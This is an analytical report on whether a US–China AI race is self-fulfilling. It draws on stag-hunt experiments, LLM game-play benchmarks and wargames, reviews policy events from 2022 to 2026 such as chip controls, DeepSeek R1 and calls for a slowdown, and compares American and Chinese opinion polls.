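| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5.4 | 27 | 0.68 | 56% |
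| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 0.03 | 56% |

With only these two strategies, mutual safety and mutual racing are both equilibria when the maximum risk is between about 51.5 and 92.1 percent. At 90 percent, a player should choose safety if there is even a 3 percent chance that the other will. Yet people played unsafely just as often at 90 percent as at 60 percent, contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's main preregistered hypothesis. The data also did not support their other preregistered hypothesis, that people's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict unsafe play.

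Real players could also change course during the race, which alters the equilibria. Always being safe is no longer an equilibrium, because a rival can be unsafe once, stay safe afterwards and win by half a step with little risk. Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. At 60 percent risk, all the equilibria then involve starting unsafe, and two such players stay unsafe throughout. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy. This analysis also predicts a large difference between the two risk levels, which did not appear. Participants may have focused more on the immediate reward for being unsafe than on a risk they would face only at the end.

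Participants behaved somewhat less safely in the 10 percent version. However, Fernández Domingos and Han added that version later, and 69 percent of its participants were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The difference was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

After these results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to choose unsafely after their rival had. When participants had just chosen safely themselves, their odds of choosing unsafely next were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just been unsafe. The odds were only about 1.3 times as high in the kind of model they had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, and the difference was not quite statistically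 significant (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent response to rivals may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each additional step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant in a model without first-round choices. After players had made an unsafe choice themselves, the estimated effect was reversed, and those who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

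If participants did respond to their rivals, they may have done so out of fear, to retaliate, or because they had learned from the rival that being unsafe paid well. Fernández Domingos and Han asked participants what they had expected from their competitor, but only afterwards and in free text. Asking for a numerical forecast before each choice would test more directly whether expectations cause racing.

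The experiment also leaves out the shared danger that can make AI competition a stag hunt. A setback harmed only the winner, so a rival's accident posed no danger to the other player. At 90 percent risk, a player's best strategy could even be to stay half a step behind an unsafe rival and let the rival face the danger. The game is closer to a contest between companies that bear the harm from their own accidents than to a race in which one side's mistake could ruin both.

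### AI models and experts as players

Governments might also take advice from AI models, which do not play these games consistently. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models written scenarios involving dangers such as military escalation and election manipulation. In 317 stag hunts, the models chose the action best for both sides 57 percent of the time on average. Individual models ranged from 20 to 85 percent. Some cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation is harder to justify in theory. Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, cooperated in 98 percent of prisoner's dilemmas and 70 percent of stag hunts. Companies have since released stronger models, so these figures may be out of date, but a government's choice of model could affect the advice it gets.

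Experts have also explored AI races in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies while facilitators decide the consequences of their actions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games. It reports that races were destabilizing and that players often made international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity and unexpected crises also strongly influenced how the games developed.

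Such games can reveal problems that a two-by-two table leaves out, such as a company resisting its own government's agreement, and can show which options experienced people think of under pressure. They are much less useful for estimating how likely a race is. The designers and facilitators decide how dangerous AI is and whether a crisis occurs, so a disastrous race may partly reflect their assumptions. The lessons also come from the facilitators' observations, with no comparison group playing the same scenario under different conditions.

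### From players to governments

Most of these experiments involved students or online participants who could win or lose a few dollars. Governments have expert staff and far more time to think, which might help them see the benefits of restraint. But a leader might be less willing to trust a rival when a mistake could endanger the country. The percentages in the experiments are therefore poor predictions of what the United States or China would do. The direction of an effect is more likely to hold for governments, especially when many experiments have found it, as they have for the trust threshold and group size.

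It is encouraging that fixed pairs succeeded, since the United States and China cannot change partners. However, a student who chose the highest effort while the partner chose the lowest earned only 60 cents less than by playing safe, and could try again in the next round. Two governments could learn to trust each other this way by starting with limits that would do little harm if the other side broke them, but they could not safely start with a limit whose violation might give the rival a decisive lead.

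The students also knew their payoffs, whereas governments have to estimate theirs. Wargames could help show which game officials think they are in. Designers could give some teams evidence that the rival was slowing down and others evidence that it was speeding up, while keeping everything else the same. If teams still raced after seeing evidence of a slowdown, the designers could ask whether they disbelieved it or wanted to win anyway.

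## News that changed US and Chinese expectations since ChatGPT

An experimenter can change what players expect of each other without changing their payoffs, but real news tends to change several things at once. When a Chinese company releases a strong AI model, American officials might conclude that China is racing, that the United States could soon fall behind, or that AI is worth more than they had thought. Any of these conclusions could lead them to race, but only the first is about what China will choose to do.

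### Expectation shocks and payoff shocks

An expectation shock is a public event that abruptly changes what states expect their rival to do. In the stag hunt, it changes p, the probability a state assigns to its rival's restraint, whereas a payoff shock changes R, S, T or P. Suppose a state has the payoffs in the first stag hunt table (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0) and is 70 percent confident that its rival will show restraint. It holds back because its confidence is above its trust threshold of 67 percent. Each kind of news below would lead it to race.

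| News about | What changes | New threshold | Choice | Choice if p then rises to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's intentions | p falls from 70% to 50% | 67% | Race | Hold back |
| The rival's capability, which makes falling behind worse | S falls from 0 to −1 | 75% | Race | Hold back |
| The value of winning | T rises from 3 to 4.5 | – | Race | Race |

All three kinds of news have the same immediate effect, so a decision to race does not show which one caused it. The state's response to later reassurance would be more informative (see the last column). One kind of shock can also cause another, since a state that learns a lead is worth more should expect its rival to have learned this too.

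For each event, it therefore helps to ask what kind of news it brought, what each government did next, and which of those steps it had already planned, since a step already under way is not a reaction to the news. A new step is better evidence of an expectation shock if officials justified it by what they expected the rival to do and would have had little reason to take it otherwise.

This method can rule out some explanations but rarely leaves only one. Both governments keep their internal records closed, and officials choose their public reasons with an audience in mind. Events also overlap. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, so any American policy that changed that winter has at least two possible causes.

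### Chip controls, then ChatGPT

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. BIS said China could use such chips for weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 30, so excitement about chatbots cannot explain the controls.

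For Beijing, the controls were mainly news about American intentions. The foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony, and in December China brought a complaint to the World Trade Organization. Its more important response was to build up its own chip industry, a policy that predated the controls. China had set up a state chip fund in 2014 and made technological self-reliance a priority in its 2021 five-year plan. In May 2024 the fund raised another 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), slightly more than its first two rounds combined. The controls may have increased this sum.

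ChatGPT was news about American capability and about how much AI might be worth. In February 2023 Wang Zhigang, China's science minister, compared OpenAI's achievement to Lionel Messi's football, saying that everyone can dribble and shoot but few can do it as well. In April the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, called for attention to both developing general AI and preventing its risks.

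The same month, China's internet regulator proposed strict rules for chatbots. It had issued rules for AI-generated content five days before ChatGPT appeared, so it was already moving in this direction. The final version, published in July, exempted systems not offered to the public and relaxed the requirements for training data. Fear of falling behind could explain the change, but so could companies' complaints that the draft was unworkable.

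Like China, the United States added safety rules while it competed in the first year after ChatGPT. On October 17, 2023, BIS extended its export controls to chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Thirteen days later, Biden ordered developers to report very large training runs and the results of safety tests to the government.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

On November 19, 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. It proposed giving AI, cloud and data center companies long-term government contracts and giving AI top priority in defense procurement. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI.

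The recommendation rested on a claim about China's intentions, and no new Chinese model or program had prompted it. Congress did not create the AGI program in the following year. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which his order compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its purpose was to use AI for scientific research at the Department of Energy.

There is little public evidence that the recommendation changed Chinese officials' plans, though they could have taken it as a sign of what influential Americans wanted. China's AI+ strategy, published nine months later, focused on spreading AI through the economy rather than building AGI.

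### What DeepSeek showed

R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek, founded by a hedge fund in Hangzhou, reported that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 only four months earlier. DeepSeek let anyone download R1, published much of its method, and charged $2.19 per million tokens (pieces of words) of output, compared with $60 for o1.

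R1 showed that a Chinese company with restricted access to chips could reproduce a recent American advance within months. On January 27 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, but also said cheaper AI would be a good thing.

Many people took DeepSeek's most famous figure, about $5.6 million, to be the cost of building R1. The figure came from DeepSeek's report on V3, an earlier model that R1 used as its starting point. DeepSeek had published that report in December, a month before the market fell. It had multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and had said that the result excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the cost of buying the chips.

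Observers also overestimated how surprising V3's low cost was. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei (2025) wrote that V3 was "not a unique breakthrough" and lay on an existing curve of falling costs. He told ChinaTalk that people who had missed the earlier steps noticed this one because the company was Chinese. Amodei led a competitor and was arguing for export controls, so he had an interest in the argument. But costs had already been falling quickly, so the point about V3's cost does not depend on his word.

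It was also a mistake to treat R1 as proof that the chip controls had failed. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which R1 was built, on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for China under the 2022 rules and could sell there legally until October 2023. V3 therefore showed what a company could do with chips that the first controls had allowed. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

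R1 was much weaker evidence of the Chinese government's intentions. It came from a private company, and a state racing for a secret lead would hardly want its best laboratory to give away its model and methods. Yet David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, inferred China's intentions from its capability. On January 27 he wrote that R1 showed Trump had been right to cancel Biden's AI order, which he said had burdened American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. "Obviously not," he added. China did regulate public chatbots, but its rules were largely about content and did not limit the pace of development.

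The news even gave a reason for restraint. If a rival can copy an advance cheaply within months, a lead is worth less and falling behind does less harm. This raises S, and in the first stag hunt table, raising S from 0 to 1 lowers the trust threshold from 67 to 50 percent. American officials mostly concluded instead that a smaller lead was a reason to hurry. Either conclusion is reasonable, depending on whether they expected the next advance to be as easy to copy.

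### How Washington and Beijing reacted to DeepSeek

Many policies that looked like reactions to R1 had begun earlier.

| Date in 2025 | Step | Already under way? |
|---|---|---|
| January 20 | Trump cancels Biden's AI order | Yes; the 2024 Republican platform promised it |
| January 20 | Premier Li Qiang includes Liang in a meeting on the government's annual report | The meeting was routine; inviting Liang was new |
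| January 21 | OpenAI and partners announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centers | Yes |
| January 23 | Trump orders an AI action plan within 180 days | Probably; the order came before the market panic |
| February 17 | Xi Jinping meets business leaders, including Liang | Unclear |
| March 5–6 | China expands its AI+ Initiative and announces a technology fund meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) | AI+ dated from 2024; the fund also covered other technologies |
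| April | The United States requires a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Partly; officials had discussed it under Biden |
| April 25 | Xi calls for self-reliance in AI at a Politburo study session, and warns of its risks | Partly; self-reliance was an older goal |

The H20 license requirement is the clearest candidate for an American reaction. The H20 is good at running reasoning models like R1, which need a lot of computing power for each answer. But in July the administration agreed to let H20 sales resume, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. If the requirement had rested on a firm new belief that China was racing, a trade concession should not have been enough to reverse it, unless the administration thought the chip made little difference.

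R1 encouraged Chinese leaders more than it alarmed them. Washington had learned about a rival, but for Beijing R1 was mostly good news about China's own capability, and Chinese leaders used it to support a strategy they already had. They honored Liang, promoted the use of AI across the economy and continued to press for domestic chips. That strategy could speed up AI development, but it does not imply that Chinese officials had come to expect the United States to race harder.

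Americans kept arguing over chip controls after DeepSeek released R1. Ten months later, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). By then both sides could cite R1 as evidence, either that the controls had failed or that they needed to be tighter.

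### Two plans in one week

On July 23, 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which proposed more than 90 federal actions to speed up innovation, build data centers and promote American technology abroad. Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, Li Qiang presented China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

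Both plans had already been in preparation, although their timing makes them look like a challenge and a reply. The American plan met the deadline in Trump's January order, and the Chinese one extended an initiative that Xi had announced in October 2023. Other governments learned how each country wanted to present itself.

Each plan combined elements of racing and restraint. The American plan included research on controlling AI systems and tests for national security risks. The Chinese plan called for risk assessment and international cooperation, but also for more computing infrastructure and wider use of AI, and it offered no limit on China's own pace. It did not persuade Washington, and in September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control and global governance of AI.

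### The calls to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed. It was the most prominent appeal for restraint since ChatGPT's release, and the people making it would have to slow down too.

Trump answered the next day that there could be guardrails, but that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that losing the edge would threaten national security. Neither argument requires a belief about whether China would slow down too. Trump spoke of the value of winning and Johnson of the danger of falling behind, so their words fit an explanation based on payoffs at least as well as one based on expecting China to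 race.

Beijing was just as unreceptive. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). An editorial in the state-run Global Times went further, calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, as quoted in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026).

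The essay gave Chinese readers grounds for this. It said a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, but it also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous and asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* had argued that democracies must lead and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Days before the essay appeared, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training on their outputs to copy their capabilities. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless.

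In the same report by Castillo and Chan, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's computing power. In the stag hunt, a slowdown that preserved an American lead would lower R, China's payoff from mutual restraint. If R fell from 4 to 3.5 and the other payoffs in the first table stayed the same, China's trust threshold would rise from 67 to 80 percent. If R fell below 3, no amount of trust would make restraint worthwhile. China could therefore reject the proposal even if it believed that American companies would slow down.

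Each government thought the proposed AI slowdown would help the other. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Trump said the campaign would help China, while Chinese state media called it American containment. If only relative position matters, they cannot both be right about who would gain overall, but both could honestly fear a loss if they made different assumptions about who would comply.

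The calls had some effect in Congress, where Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries endorsed a slowdown and Johnson proposed a meeting with industry. However, Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged a major safety law unlikely before a serious incident. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to open a channel for AI incidents. It is hard to credit Amodei's essay with this result, because the two governments had planned their summit and expected to discuss AI there before the essay drew their attention.

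### China's proposed export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 more technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 would be banned from export and 26 would need permission; 23 of the 40 concern AI. The bans would cover large models trained on key sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve defense, core government work or critical infrastructure.

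The draft would leave much of China's AI business unrestricted. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and technology that was already public would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The public could comment until November 15, but exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement.

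The commerce ministry did not present the October draft as a countermeasure, though China had retaliated against American restrictions before. On August 5 it answered a series of them with tighter controls on drone exports, a security review of imported printers and copiers, and measures against six American entities, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). The ministry described the October revision as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). China had revised the same list in 2020, 2023 and 2025, which supports the claim that the revision was routine. By July, well before the September dispute, China had also discussed limits on foreign access to its most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

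The more likely explanation is that China now has AI technology worth guarding. American officials could learn from the draft that Beijing regards its models as strategic assets, which is news about capability and the value of leading. The draft is weak evidence of racing, because keeping a technology at home does not speed up its development. The ministry also gave misuse as a reason, citing systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves.

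AsiaOne reports that the abilities of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, worried Beijing about cyberattacks and led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. News of the model's dangers thus encouraged both tighter control and faster development.

### New chip curbs before the Shenzhen summit

On November 16, as Trump left for a meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using restricted American chips in other countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply chips to any data center that will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. It also requires a license for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies.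 Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt too, which fits BIS's stated aim of hindering the training of advanced models.

The rule had been coming for a long time, though its timing suggested a calculated message to Xi. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) notes that Trump often takes or threatens such measures before meetings with Beijing. But BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind Biden's global chip-licensing rule, and then took 18 months to replace it. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) calls the new rule "long-awaited", and BIS describes the remote-access control as "a logical extension of existing controls."

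Domestic politics helps explain why the rule appeared when it did. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on November 12 in a scandal involving an employee of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities were investigating over chip diversion. The Commerce Department was under pressure for failing to stop smuggling. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) describes divisions within the administration and a confrontation in the Situation Room between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council then wrote the rule, which is unusual for one that Commerce issues. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds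 that observers expected intense congressional oversight.

Washington had learned that Chinese companies could use more American computing power than the controls were meant to allow. For supporters of the rule, that was reason enough to back it, even without a new belief about Chinese intentions. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race".

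A government could also want such a rule because it hoped to slow its own development. If China has less computing power, the United States loses less by holding back, so S rises and the American trust threshold falls. But the rule has the opposite effect on China if Chinese officials see it as a bid for dominance. Guo said the rule ran counter to the two countries' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way."

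These statements are weak evidence that beliefs changed, because Chinese officials had accused Washington of abusing export controls in much the same words in October 2022. Behavior at the summit suggests that the rule did limited damage. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. They met on November 19, the day the rule took effect. The day before, Xi had called for closer coordination on AI among Asia-Pacific economies (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*).

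Better evidence of whether the licensing rule changed China's expectations may come early in 2027. The US–China trade truce runs until January 10, and data centers that already serve Chinese companies have until about February 17 to obtain licenses. If China saw the rule as proof of American hostility, it might let the truce lapse or start projects it had not already planned. A change in its expectations would be harder to infer if it only extended its existing support for domestic chips.

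### News that pointed to restraint

News that pointed to racing seems to have changed policy more than news that pointed to restraint. The advances of 2022 and 2023 preceded tighter chip rules, and R1 probably contributed to the H20 license. After the calls to slow down in September 2026, the two governments agreed to talk and to report incidents, but the agreement does not limit how fast either develops AI.

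But governments also seem to have responded more to what AI systems could do than to what people urged them to do, whether the news pointed to racing or restraint. The commission's call for a Manhattan Project pointed to racing, and it too produced little. Biden's 2023 order imposed reporting duties as alarm about AI's dangers grew, so such alarm could also lead to binding rules.

The appeals for restraint also gave each country almost no evidence of how the other would act. Amodei, Altman and Musk could tell Beijing what some American companies wanted, but Trump's reply a day later was better evidence of what Washington would do. Washington could learn nothing from China's governance plan about how fast Chinese laboratories would go. A fair comparison with R1 would need an equally concrete event, such as the discovery that a leading Chinese laboratory had abandoned a large training run because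 it was too dangerous. The record contains no such event, so it is unclear whether Washington would have slowed down in response.

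## What officials, experts and the public believe about the rival

A government's actions rarely show what it believes, but surveys can ask about beliefs directly. To find out whether an AI race is self-fulfilling, researchers would need to know four things about the people who shape it:

- whether they think the rival is racing
- how likely they think the rival would be to hold back if their own country did
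- what they think the rival believes about their own country
- whether they want restraint whatever the rival does, only if the rival also holds back, or not at all

Pollsters have mostly asked about other things, such as whether AI is developing too fast or whether it is important to lead.

### Two questions that would identify the game

To find out which game an American respondent thinks the two countries are playing, a pollster could ask whether the United States should slow AI development if China does, and whether it should if China does not.

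| If China slows down | If China does not | Game the respondent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Slow down | Restraint is always best |
| Slow down | Race | Stag hunt |
| Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock |
| Race | Slow down | Chicken |

Asking "Should we stay ahead of China?" cannot replace these questions, because people can say yes for different reasons. A person with stag-hunt preferences may say yes because she expects China to race, while one with prisoner's-dilemma preferences would say yes whatever he expected China to do. Someone could also want both countries to accept a limit and the US to stay ahead within it.

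### What Americans say about slowing down

Large majorities of Americans favor caution when the question doesn't mention the rival. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll that the Associated Press and the research organization NORC conducted just after the calls for a slowdown in September. Similar polls include Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), as well as Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* and a Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall describe in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, both from 2025.

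| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 2,140 adults, September 2026 (Labow) | Speed of AI development in the United States | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Verasight, 1,509 adults, July–August 2025 | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks | 67% favor, 16% oppose |
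| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Keeping safety and data security rules or developing AI as quickly as possible | 80% rules, 9% speed |

Someone who favors a pause in these polls may be imagining one that China joins, or may not have thought about China at all.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, while 22 percent thought it not too important or not at all important. The question did not mention the possible downsides of leading or whether China might accept limits on AI.

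Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. For the American Compass AI and China Survey (2026), YouGov asked 1,000 registered voters in May 2026 how important it was to win the AI race with China. Thirty-two percent said very important and 18 percent somewhat important, but 25 percent chose the answer that AI is not a race and everyone benefits from technological progress. Without that option, they would have had to rate the importance of winning a race they did not believe in, or say they were unsure.

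Two readings of one RAND survey show how easily people can overinterpret such results. In March and April 2025, 72 percent of 2,000 adults rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public and policymakers agreed, at least for the moment, and cites the White House's declaration of a race for dominance. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) instead emphasizes whom people would trust to operate advanced AI. "None of the above" was the most popular answer, but more than half of those who chose something else picked a multinational or public-private partnership. People who cared more about American leadership were more likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above."

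So people can want both to lead and to cooperate. But the survey doesn't show support for a limit shared with China, because a multinational partnership could consist entirely of American allies and a public-private one could be entirely American.

Other polls have asked Americans to weigh AI safety against staying ahead of China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll five months later in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Both polls asked about the US holding back alone, so people who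 reject that may still want mutual restraint rather than a race.

### When the question mentions what others do

The closest thing to a test of whether people's preferences depend on a rival is a Gallup survey about AI-enabled weapons, which polled 3,128 Americans in April and May 2025. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 39 percent were in favor of developing them and 48 percent against. Support rose to 53 percent when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building such weapons. So at least 14 percent of respondents supported developing them only if another country was doing so. The true share could be larger, since some of the original 39 percent may have assumed that other countries were already building the weapons.

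A University of Maryland survey asked Americans about a mutual ban, which Gallup's question did not offer. After reading arguments on both sides, 74 percent favored working toward a treaty that would ban lethal autonomous weapons and create an international agency to enforce the ban. Most respondents found it convincing that limits on the United States and its allies could give enemies the upper hand, but even more were convinced by the arguments for a treaty, such as the danger of losing control of the weapons.

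If the 53 percent and the 74 percent had come from the same sample, at least 27 percent of respondents would have had stag-hunt preferences, wanting a ban for everyone but also wanting to build the weapons if a rival did. The figures come from different samples and describe somewhat different weapons, so they are only weak evidence that many Americans have such preferences. They are also a poor guide to views on general-purpose AI, which brings economic benefits that autonomous weapons do not.

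### What Americans believe about China

In May 2026, almost eight in ten Americans said China wanted to be the dominant world leader, according to OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026). This is a belief about China's general aims. Even if China wants dominance, it might hold back on AI if its leaders think racing is too dangerous.

Americans also tend not to distinguish Chinese companies from the state. When American Compass asked voters to choose between two descriptions, 70 percent chose the one in which the Communist Party controls both private companies and the military, so that anything that helps one can help the other. People who believe this will probably treat a strong model from a private Chinese company as evidence about the government's plans, as David Sacks did with DeepSeek's R1.

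Many Americans think China is already ahead. Pew Research Center found that 36 percent considered China more advanced in AI, 12 percent chose the United States, and 33 percent weren't sure, though American models led on published test scores in late 2026. In a Gallup survey reported in Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025), only 15 percent were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade. Such beliefs can make falling behind seem more likely or more dangerous, but they don't show how people expect China to respond to American restraint.

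### What the Chinese public believes about the United States

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy surveyed 2,000 people in mainland China online in July and September 2025 for its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025). Of the respondents, 79 percent agreed that the core of American strategy was to contain China's development and rise. Only 13 percent thought the United States hoped for healthy competition, and 15 percent thought it hoped to cooperate for common prosperity.

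Later that year, researchers from the Carter Center and Emory University surveyed 2,506 Chinese adults. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* (2026) reports that 73 percent saw the United States as a threat to China's national security, up from 61 percent in a summer survey. Part of the rise could come from changes in wording, because the researchers used the summer survey to refine their questions. Yet 68 percent thought the two countries had common interests in technological innovation, and 71 percent in global security. People can see common interests and still expect the United States to race.

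The Chinese public seems less worried about AI itself. In the CISS survey, 30 percent rated uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI as a high or very high threat to China. Twice as many gave that rating to strategic competition with the United States. In a survey by the accounting firm KPMG, cited by the website Lawfare, 69 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

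In Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*, students at two elite universities tended to oppose a six-month worldwide pause in developing large AI systems. The pause would also bind the United States, so distrust of Americans does not obviously explain their opposition, although some may have doubted that other countries would comply. According to a summary of the survey, the students ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, yet 61 percent thought it would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. If Chinese officials think as these students do, reassurance about American intentions might achieve less than evidence that AI is dangerous.

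### Does each public misjudge the other?

Most Americans think China wants to dominate the world, but OPB's *Chinese public is divided over whether to seek global dominance* (2025) reports that Chinese respondents were split between dominance and shared leadership. Americans may not be misperceiving China, since they were presumably thinking of its leaders, whose aims can differ from those of the public.

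An American Compass survey suggests that the Chinese public is too pessimistic in believing that the United States is trying to contain China, though the belief has some basis on AI. Two-thirds of American voters wanted President Trump to seek a deal with Xi that would increase economic cooperation, and only 12 percent preferred a hard line that would separate the two economies. But 58 percent of the same voters wanted to ban all sales of AI chips to China.

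These comparisons concern what each public thinks the other country wants. None of the figures above directly measures second-order belief, which would require asking Chinese respondents what Americans think China wants and comparing their answers with what Americans actually think.

### How far the answers can be trusted

Chinese respondents may hide opinions that the government would dislike. Lawfare describes a state that suppresses dissent, and The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war* (2026) notes that public opinion there is hard to track. The belief that Washington wants to contain China matches the official position, so respondents can safely express it whether or not they hold it. They might be more reluctant to say that China is racing recklessly or should slow down before the US does.

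Researchers can use a list experiment to reduce the number of respondents who hide a sensitive opinion. They give half of the respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "China should slow AI development even if the United States does not." Respondents report only how many statements they agree with. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second averages 2.1, about 30 percent agree with the sensitive statement. The method requires a large sample and does not reveal which individuals agree.

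Americans can criticize their government more safely than people in China can, but some may answer polls to support their party rather than say what they believe. Pew Research Center found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important. Some of that gap may reflect how respondents feel about a president who uses winning as a slogan. Pollsters could test this by paying respondents for accurate answers, but only on questions with a checkable answer, such as how the two countries' models will score on a certain date.

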